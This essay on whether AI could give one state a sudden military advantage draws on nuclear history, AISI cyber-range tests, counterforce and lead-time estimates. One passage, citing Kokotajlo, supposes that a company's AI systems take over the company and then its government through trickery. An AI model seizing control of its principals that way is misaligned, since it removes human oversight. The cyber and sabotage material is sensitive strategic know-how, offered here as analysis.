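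*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) raises the objection that matters most for a sudden advantage, which is that a government that knows its opponent has the bomb will usually avoid a confrontation unless it cares enough to run the risk. The crises that do occur therefore involve unusually determined opponents, and the threats often fail. This selection does not happen when the threat takes the target by surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), argues that a large nuclear advantage should then raise the chance of success. Downes and Glaser put the overall success rate at 30 percent.

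The atomic bomb took Japan by surprise in August 1945. Its leaders had gone to war without knowing that the weapon would exist, and after Nagasaki they could not tell how many more the Americans had. Japan surrendered within days, though it was already losing badly and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. Stalin, by contrast, had known about the American project for years and could decide in advance which risks to take. A rival that kept a new weapon secret until it was ready might therefore have more success with threats than the statistics suggest.

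### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation for American restraint. It fits the Berlin crisis well but fits 1946 poorly, because when Truman learned that September that only about six bombs remained, he thought that was "enough to win a war". (American Diplomacy puts his discovery of the true figures in 1947, when a witness thought he looked "grim and gray".) Nor does the shortage explain why Truman used no bombs in 1950, when American troops were fighting a desperate war in Korea and the United States had 299 bombs to the Soviet Union's perhaps five.

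A larger stockpile would not have solved the problem, because nuclear threats could achieve only so much. The United States could destroy Moscow with a bomb, but it could not use one to hold an election in Poland or inspect a laboratory in the Urals. The monopoly offers little direct evidence of what such threats could achieve, however, because the United States never gave Stalin a clear nuclear ultimatum. Truman later claimed to have sent one over Iran in 1946, but historians have found no record of it.

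The third explanation is that Truman was unwilling to use the bomb. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reviews a 2025 book by a historian of nuclear weapons, which argues that Truman did not fully understand that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more bombs be dropped without his permission. He kept the stockpile with a civilian agency, against the wishes of the armed forces. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic unit, was astonished to learn that his plans for using the bomb violated a presidential order.

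Wellerstein's account explains the early years better than the shortage of bombs does, because Truman held back even when he thought he had enough. But his reluctance had limits. He approved the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and in September 1948 he told his advisers that he prayed he would never have to use atomic weapons again but would if necessary. It is unknown what he would have done if the Soviet army had invaded Western Europe.

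These restraints would not apply equally to everyone who gained a sudden lead. A shortage would hold back anyone whose weapon needed rare materials and special factories, but not for long, and it would hardly matter if the weapon were software that its owner could copy. Unwillingness to use the weapon depends on who is in charge. Truman's restraint is no evidence of what Hitler or Stalin would have done with the same monopoly, and even Truman's successor might have chosen differently.

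The limits of threats are the most general of the three, because they come from the weapon rather than its owner. They would apply to anyone who can destroy a rival but cannot occupy or disarm it, though they would be much weaker for someone who could disable the rival's forces precisely, with few deaths and little risk of retaliation. The American monopoly is therefore good evidence that the power to destroy does not automatically bring control, but poor evidence about a lead that makes such precise attacks possible.

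### From monopoly to mutual deterrence

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but the Soviet Union remained vulnerable and the United States kept a large advantage for years. A handful of bombs at known sites might not survive a surprise attack. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each bomb, independently of the others, it has a 77 percent chance of destroying an arsenal of five (0.95 raised to the power 5). For an arsenal of 100, the chance is about 0.6 percent. The Soviet Union also had few aircraft that could reach American cities until the mid-1950s.

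Both countries then built far more weapons and made them harder to destroy. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). The United States kept some bombers in the air around the clock until 1968 and afterwards kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. It put missiles in underground silos and, from 1960, in submarines. Submarines were almost impossible to find at sea, although some writers now think AI could make them easier to find. The Soviet Union also built silos and missile submarines during the 1960s.

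By the end of that decade neither country could expect to disarm the other. A surprise attack that destroyed 95 percent of 1,000 warheads would still leave 50, as many as the entire American stockpile in 1948, and most would be far more powerful. Each government knew that attacking first would probably lead to the destruction of its own cities. This is mutual deterrence, and it depends more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on who has more. Norris argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical improvement, so American superiority never lasted. He also thinks that keeping bombers and missiles on constant alert was dangerous, and that both countries were lucky to get through their crises without a war.

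## How AI could produce a sudden advantage

Some writers think AI could end mutual nuclear deterrence by locating the weapons that would now survive a surprise attack. Others expect AI to bring a sudden advantage by speeding up weapons research, breaking into computer networks, or letting commanders direct much larger forces.

Some of these proposals treat AI as a new weapon, and others as a way to make an army more competent at nearly everything. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, an early statement of the second view, Horowitz (2018) compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have no single military purpose but improve many kinds of equipment. AI can steer a drone, search video for vehicles or help plan a campaign. An opponent can often find a countermeasure to a particular weapon, but can respond to general competence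 only by becoming more competent too. Competence also tends to arrive more slowly, because an army has to change its habits to benefit.

Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning programs for one kind of task, and left superintelligence aside. AI systems have since become much more general, so the comparison with electricity fits them better than it fitted the programs of 2018. But the most ambitious argument for a sudden advantage is that AI, unlike electricity, will invent things.

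### Faster weapons research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human. They would invent weapons so quickly that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technical lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He imagines the military progress of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft, taking less than a decade.

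The argument rests on a multiplication:

equivalent lead = lead in calendar years × speed-up of progress

| Lead | Progress 10 times as fast | 20 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 60 years | 90 years |

If a century of progress happened in a decade, progress would be ten times as fast. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 to 30 years at the old rate, but a lead of one year would equal only ten. For a one-year lead to match the Gulf War figure, progress would have to be at least 20 times as fast. Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of a few months might be enough if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time.

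The multiplication works only if the whole process of arming speeds up. An army gains nothing from a design until engineers have tested it, factories have made it in quantity and soldiers have learned to use it. Suppose a new aircraft normally takes ten years: four for design and two each for testing, manufacture and training. If AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the aircraft takes 6.4 years, so the overall speed-up is only 1.6. A three-year lead would then be worth less than five years of ordinary progress. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work d times as fast, the overall speed-up s is:

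s = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/d)

Even if design took no time, the aircraft would still take six years. AI can make the whole project ten times faster only if it speeds up more than 90 percent of the work.

Engineers could replace some tests with simulations, but a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on. China's jet engines were still failing on the ground after decades of work. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, call the lack of large amounts of good data a fundamental limit on AI in specialised fields such as warfighting. AI became so good at writing computer code partly because researchers can check code in seconds, but they cannot check a new missile that way.

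Aschenbrenner answers that robots will automate the factories too, and that the leading economy might then grow by tens of percent a year. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first will be about twice as large after three years and ten times as large after ten. Most of the industrial advantage would therefore arrive after the one to three years that his argument allows for the lead.

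Training might be less of an obstacle, because autonomous weapons need fewer skilled operators and every copy of a program is equally capable. But commanders would have to learn what the weapons could do while the weapons changed every few months. The Gulf War is also an unreliable comparison, since Biddle's simulations suggest that American forces with the same equipment would still have won, but with much heavier losses, against troops who made no serious mistakes.

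Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much "frictions" would slow progress, but he argues that a decisive lead needs no godlike inventions. That is a good answer to people who doubt that superintelligence could invent anything decisive, but it doesn't address the time needed to flight-test weapons and build factories. His argument is most convincing for software and for weapons that existing factories can make. Faster research is a rise in competence that produces new weapons, and rivals would have a chance to counter those weapons only if they arrived slowly enough.

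### Keeping discoveries secret

Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in 2019, with less dramatic assumptions. He supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year lead during the industrial era would have let one country dominate the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough with AI. The leading project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it could use whatever others published and keep its own discoveries secret.

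The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a project that hoards its technology will lose to projects that trade. Companies get much of what they need by paying for other companies' private technology, and a company that sells nothing has less money to do so. Suppose two companies start with equal budgets. One sells its discoveries and doubles its budget every year. The other keeps its discoveries secret and raises enough from investors to increase its budget by 50 percent a year. After three years, the secretive company has 42 percent of its rival's budget (1.5³ ÷ 2³).

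Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for several years without profits. He conceded that this gets harder when the whole economy is growing very fast, because investors who can afford the project one year may not be able to the next. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. A company may not have to choose between selling its technology and hoarding it, since it can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano's objection therefore applies mainly to a company that refuses to sell anything, and he accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily.

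Kokotajlo then found a different mistake, which he believes all his critics had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its nearest rival finds 100 a year, the rival is three years behind. If both then find ideas ten times as fast, the rival can match those 300 in less than four months. The lead is still worth only three years of progress at the old rate. To stay three years ahead at the new rate, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

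This correction also affects Aschenbrenner's multiplication, which assumes the calendar lead stays the same while progress accelerates. The lead would stay the same if every project kept all its discoveries secret and followed the same path a few years apart, but not if most of the leader's progress came from published research that also speeds up its rivals. So a project has to produce much of its own acceleration to keep its lead.

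Kokotajlo still thinks that one company might manage this if it was doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gives no calculation for the figure. He imagines the company taking over its government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than by fighting it, which would resemble Cortés's conquest of Mexico more than the Gulf War. He thinks the company's own AI systems would probably have taken over the company first.

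### Cyberattack

Cyberattack avoids most of the delays in testing and manufacture, because a program needs no factory and an attacker can copy it at almost no cost. It is also the proposed route with the most direct evidence. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked three OpenAI models to take control of part of a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and had not deliberately left a way in.

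| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Older, weakly defended | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | New, hardened | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | New, hardened | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | New, hardened | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). A model first completed the older test only in April (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the new network "to hold for a lot longer".

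The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. A configuration error gave the models better starting access than the institute had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not rely on cloud services. The models had only one narrow goal. However, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved their results.

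Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were 78 percent, twelve straight successes would happen only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all the runs were against the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other targets.

The low cost matters as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts, whereas a government would struggle to find and train thousands of expert hackers. An attacker could therefore try many targets at once and accept a high failure rate.

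AISI's test covers only breaking into a company network that no one is defending. To gain a military advantage, an attacker would also have to get into defended military systems and stay hidden until the damage would be useful. Its forces would then have to exploit the confusion before the defenders restored their systems. The British had no plan for exploiting the breakthrough when their tanks broke the German line at Cambrai.

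Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has so far seen AI make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more common. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. A general rise in attackers' competence would produce this pattern. A single flaw in a program is more like a secret weapon, because it may become useless soon after its first use, once the defender finds and repairs it, but an attacker who can keep finding new flaws does not depend on any one of them.

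Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws first. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project, which maintains software that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But organisations are not protected until they install the repairs. If an attacker needs ten days to exploit a flaw and a defender needs 30 to repair it, the defender is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day but tests and approvals keep the defender's at 30, the exposure grows to 29 days.

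Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, likewise argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a faulty automatic repair could shut down a hospital. For now, this gives every capable attacker the same advantage over defenders. A country would get a sudden advantage over its rivals from this only if it had much better models than they did or had secured its own networks first.

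### Finding and striking nuclear forces

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. These drones do not exist, so his claim rests mainly on how much he expects superintelligence to invent. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case, based largely on existing ideas. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

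| What the attacker must do | How AI could help, according to Pimpale |
|---|---|
| Prevent the defender from launching on warning | Confuse or delay the warning system; use faster missiles |
| Find and destroy submarines | Build many radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones to follow each submarine |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Use the same radar satellites |
| Destroy every missile silo | Build more accurate missiles |
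| Stop the missiles that survive | Put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the reluctance to use nuclear weapons | Use smaller, more accurate warheads that kill far fewer people |

His main measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side with the missiles wins a spending race. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the side with the missiles has no such help, the advantage shifts to the defender.

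The example depends on AI cutting costs a hundredfold. Pimpale expects only about a tenfold cut, which would lower the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. His evidence does not clearly support even the tenfold figure. At two American launch companies, research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production 31 to 51 percent. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

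Pimpale has a partial answer, because part of the production cost pays for other companies' research. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Paperwork and security clearances also add heavily to the cost of military products. A large saving is therefore plausible, and a much richer attacker might win a spending race even at equal prices. But neither point shows that the whole system would become ten times cheaper.

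The sensors have limits too. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine only in certain conditions. Laser satellites could detect a stationary submarine, but only in clear weather and down to about 200 metres. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would need underwater drones to keep following submarines after a satellite had found them.

An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success. Even a 95 percent chance of destroying each weapon would probably leave part of a large arsenal intact, and one surviving submarine might carry a hundred warheads or more. A defence that stops 99 percent of warheads would stop all of a hundred only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Two guests on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez add that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the actual target, so even a country with a very good system could not be sure it would work. They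 consider cyberattack the most plausible way to stop a nuclear response, because the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are easier to reach than leaders in deep bunkers.

The defender can respond by building more silos, submarines and launchers, though Pimpale warns that these may cost more than the weapons that destroy them. Decoys could be much cheaper. Suppose the defender hides 100 launchers among 10,000 similar lorries, and the attacker's sensors recognise 95 percent of the launchers but mistake 5 percent of the lorries for launchers. The attacker then has 595 targets, of which only 95 are real, and still misses five launchers. AI might reduce these errors, but the defender could also use AI to design better decoys.

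The defender can also try to close the gap in AI by copying the leader's technology, disrupting its supply of chips or sabotaging its training runs. It could even attack the leader's data centres, but that would probably start a war. Pimpale thinks such steps would work only if the defender acted early. A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that armies use for research, but the leader would have little reason to sign if only its rival gained.

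Rivals would see thousands of satellites going into orbit years before a disarming system on this scale was ready, so it would lack the surprise that the atomic bomb had in 1945. The warning would give them time to respond, but it could also frighten them into keeping their missiles on higher alert, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. Pimpale expects this danger to begin before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. His case is closer to a new weapon than to a general rise in competence, because it depends on particular satellites, drones and interceptors that an opponent can try to defeat.

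### Command and mass

AI may also change how armies fight without any single invention on that scale. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 paper by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, divides warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. It concludes that the American military should look for ways to use AI that favour mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Under mission command, officers tell their subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how.

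The argument for large numbers of drones uses a mathematical model from the time of the First World War, evidently Lanchester's. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, so 100 drones would each need to be about 90 times as effective to match 950 (9.5²). AI makes such swarms more practical by reducing the need for pilots. A swarm of 950 needs 950 people if each drone has its own pilot, but only 19 if one person can supervise 50 drones.

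The square law has fitted real battles poorly, so this is a reason to take numbers seriously, but it is not a forecast. It also assumes that the whole swarm can reach the fight. Small, short-range drones may be formidable along a land border but of little use across an ocean. The advice would suit many countries besides the United States, because a country that cannot afford the best aircraft may still be able to build many simple ones.

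In Pimpale's case, the attacker benefits from AI that finds hidden forces, whereas Burdette and colleagues see promise in AI that helps forces mislead an enemy. Which effect will be stronger probably depends on where the forces are, since a decoy lorry is easier to make than a decoy submarine that moves and sounds like a real one.

AI could let a headquarters collect reports from every unit and direct them all. But an army that waits for a central computer's orders may be unable to act when the enemy jams its communications, much as French units in 1940 suffered when orders came too late. Mission command reduces that risk by letting units keep acting without new orders.

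Faster decisions can matter a great deal when a target is about to move. If a launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes and an army takes 30 minutes to find it and fire, the launcher will be gone before the army fires. If AI cuts those 30 minutes to 15, the army can hit the launcher before it moves. But faster intelligence has not always been enough. Grossman and Goldman describe an American system in Iraq in 2007 that got information to troops in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks, yet the United States still struggled to secure the country.

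Militaries have used AI in the wars of 2026. In Ukraine, self-guiding drones get around Russian jamming with an image-recognition program that steers once the pilot has selected a target. Grossman and Goldman point out that expensive weapons have used this kind of guidance since the 1970s. AI and cheap electronics have put it on mass-produced drones, which improves the weapon but relies on an old idea. American forces also used language models to help choose targets in Iran, but nobody can tell how many of their strikes AI made possible or improved.

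Both uses fit Horowitz's view of AI as a technology that improves other equipment and methods. They also support Grossman and Goldman's argument that an army needs good data and a way to get a "good enough" model into service more than it needs the newest model. Projects often fail because the data are poor, the computers cannot handle the work, or the model never leaves the laboratory. The country with the best AI researchers might therefore gain less than one whose armed forces learn faster. Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States could fall behind in this way, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier.

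## How long an AI lead could last

Every route to an AI advantage depends on how long the lead lasts, because faster research, cyberattack and better command all help much less once a rival has a comparable model. By late 2026 the best American models were months rather than years ahead of the best Chinese ones, though the exact gap depends on what researchers measure.

### The gap in 2026

Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the company that made them. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and anyone with enough computers can run a copy. The gap between closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

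Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the American lead "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Other estimates are less dramatic. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and every model that led it from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open and closed models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's results on hacking tasks.

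| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the American leader | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese model and the American leader | March 2026 | 2.7% | Business Today |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
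| Open and closed models on hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Clark |

A single index can yield two different estimates of how long a lead is. Edwards and Emberson found that open models were four months behind and scored 8 points lower. Epoch AI reports that the leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

The gap also changes with each release. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index and ranked fourth in the world, according to the index's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index. Open models were then about 3 points behind closed ones. By early December the gap was 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot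 AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the model's own score also changed between reports.

### What benchmarks miss

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The choice of tests made a large difference. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat one recent American model on 30, another on 19 and a third on only 12, according to a count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

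A week after the release, the British and American testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to attack a small simulated company network and to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
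| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Exploits that could run any code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

A small difference in reliability can produce a large gap on long tasks. If one model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and another 95 percent, they look nearly equal on short tests, but the first will complete 32 steps in a row 52 percent of the time (0.98³²) and the second only 19 percent. Military work consists largely of long tasks, so a general benchmark probably understates the American lead in the skills that matter for war. A gap in hacking ability can also be partly deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing its weights.

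Benchmarks also leave out unreleased models, and the leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. If a company uses a model internally for six months before release and its rivals release theirs immediately, a public gap of four months means a real gap of ten. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so outsiders cannot simply add six months to every estimate.

Finally, a score describes one copy of a model. A country with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many copies, which gives it a large advantage even if both countries have the same model.

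### What shortens a lead

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point expects rivals to copy an AI breakthrough in months or even weeks. He contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built one, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can control it. AI researchers publish their methods in detail, and the chips are commercial products.

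Published methods also reduce the computing a rival needs. Dotterrer reports that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so matching a given model takes about a third as much computing each year. A company with a fifth of the leader's computing power could therefore match the leader's present model in about a year and a half just by waiting for better methods (3^1.5 ≈ 5). American data-centre companies outspend their Chinese counterparts about five to one, but the measured gap is well under a year and a half, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference in other ways.

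One possibility is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said it was not the only explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, specifically accused Moonshot. According to The Decoder, K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. That is plausible, because American models normally refuse to write exploits, so a company copying them would get few examples to learn from. But a company that put less effort into its model's hacking ability would get the same results.

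Moonshot denies the accusation and credits its own designs. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This shows that Moonshot can make progress without easy access to answers from American models. It does not show that K3 was built without distillation, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and would have inherited anything gained that way.

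Theft could close a gap faster than either method. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fit on a portable hard drive. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked, and within weeks outside developers had made versions that followed instructions better or ran on smaller computers. Stolen weights can be used at once, unlike stolen drawings of a jet engine. But the thief still needs data centres to run many copies, and cannot learn from the weights how to train the next model.

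Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them. China now depends less on hiring researchers from abroad. According to figures Dotterrer cites, American institutions' share of top AI researchers fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. Nearly all of the roughly 200 authors behind DeepSeek's R1 model, which rivalled the best American systems in January 2025, had studied at Chinese universities.

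### What lengthens a lead

Computing power is the hardest ingredient to copy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips, while American companies acted against distillation (The Information, *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*). Moonshot trains its models largely on rented computers outside China. If it loses them all, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned a new model for November but may not release it until 2027 (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). Tencent has also delayed its next model (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026).

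If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Its average lag would therefore grow by about three months even if each new model were as good on its release date as before. The lag would grow further if having less computing also made the models worse. But these forecasts come from the first weeks of the new rules, and earlier controls did not last. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, although most of the world's largest computing clusters still used chips of that generation. China also has more than twice America's electricity-generating capacity, which will matter more if it gets enough chips.

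A company can also lengthen its lead by keeping its methods secret, though it loses sales by doing so, as Christiano described. AI may make secrets harder to keep. In *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give the example of public-key cryptography, which British intelligence discovered and kept secret for years until academics found it independently. An AI system could rediscover such a method without anyone stealing a document. Pruet and colleagues add that an adversary might find it almost impossible to see a discovery made inside a small data centre. A leader could therefore hide new work more easily but lose each secret sooner.

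AI that speeds up its own development could extend a lead the most. As in Aschenbrenner's multiplication, a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability when progress accelerates, provided that the rival cannot copy the leader's results. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year (2^0.5), and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month (2^6). A lead too short to matter today could be decisive during such rapid progress, unless the leader ran short of chips or experiments first.

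### Discovery and adoption

A leader also has to put its models to use. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, which depends more on a wide base of engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools across many industries. Horowitz makes a similar point about armies in his adoption-capacity theory.

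Dotterrer applies this reasoning to AI. If every country soon has the same ideas, the advantage goes to the country that puts them into service fastest. China's system for moving civilian technology into its armed forces is designed to do this quickly. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models also strengthen Chinese industry.

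Suppose the United States develops a model today and takes 24 months to put it into service. China develops an equal model six months later but needs only 12 months to adopt it. China then has its model in service after 18 months, six months before the United States, even though the United States developed its model first.

One reply is that AI could do much of the work of adoption, such as writing the software that connects a model to old equipment, testing the result and training the people who will use it. If this cut adoption to three months in both countries, the United States would have the model in service after three months and China after nine, so the country that made the discovery would be ahead again. The argument that adoption matters more than discovery therefore becomes weaker as AI gets better at this work.

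So far the reply is mostly a prediction. AI can shorten the technical work, but officials still have to approve a system, pay for equipment and decide how far to trust it. The Pentagon now wants new commercial models in its systems within 30 days of release, which suggests that installation need not take years. But an army can install a model without using it well. The US Army trains some officers as AI specialists, and Dotterrer reports that they are promoted less often than other officers because their studies take up the years when they should have held key posts. Better software would not fix that. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

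### What a trailing state could do

A state that cannot catch up by copying the leader may attack before the leader gets too far ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe a simple contest between two countries. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The other country is permanently behind and must wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

Their answer depends on how ability grows. If it improves gradually as computing increases, the trailing country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a little more computing suddenly brings a decisive advantage, attack becomes more attractive, because waiting could cost the country far more than a war now. They make this argument in words and cite other work for the formal mathematics, but a short inequality shows the main idea. Let C be the cost of attacking, including retaliation, and L the loss if the leader gains a decisive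 advantage and uses it. Let p be the chance of that loss if nobody attacks, and q the chance that an attack prevents it. Attacking pays only if:

C < q × p × L

Suppose C is 50 and both chances are one half. With gradual progress, L might be 20, so an attack would save only 5 on average and the country should wait. With an abrupt jump, L might be 1,000, and an attack would save 250, more than C. But if the attack had only a 5 percent chance of working, it would save just 25, and waiting would be better. A trailing country therefore has most reason to attack if it expects an abrupt jump and believes sabotage will work.

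AI could also improve unevenly, with extraordinary ability in a few areas, which is close to what the tests of Kimi K3 showed. Pruet and colleagues add that steady improvement can have abrupt effects. Suppose a trap looks harmless for five moves and causes harm on the sixth. A system that plans only five moves ahead will miss the danger, so an opponent that plans six could set traps that the first system cannot see.

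*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could be stabilising. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattack and, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

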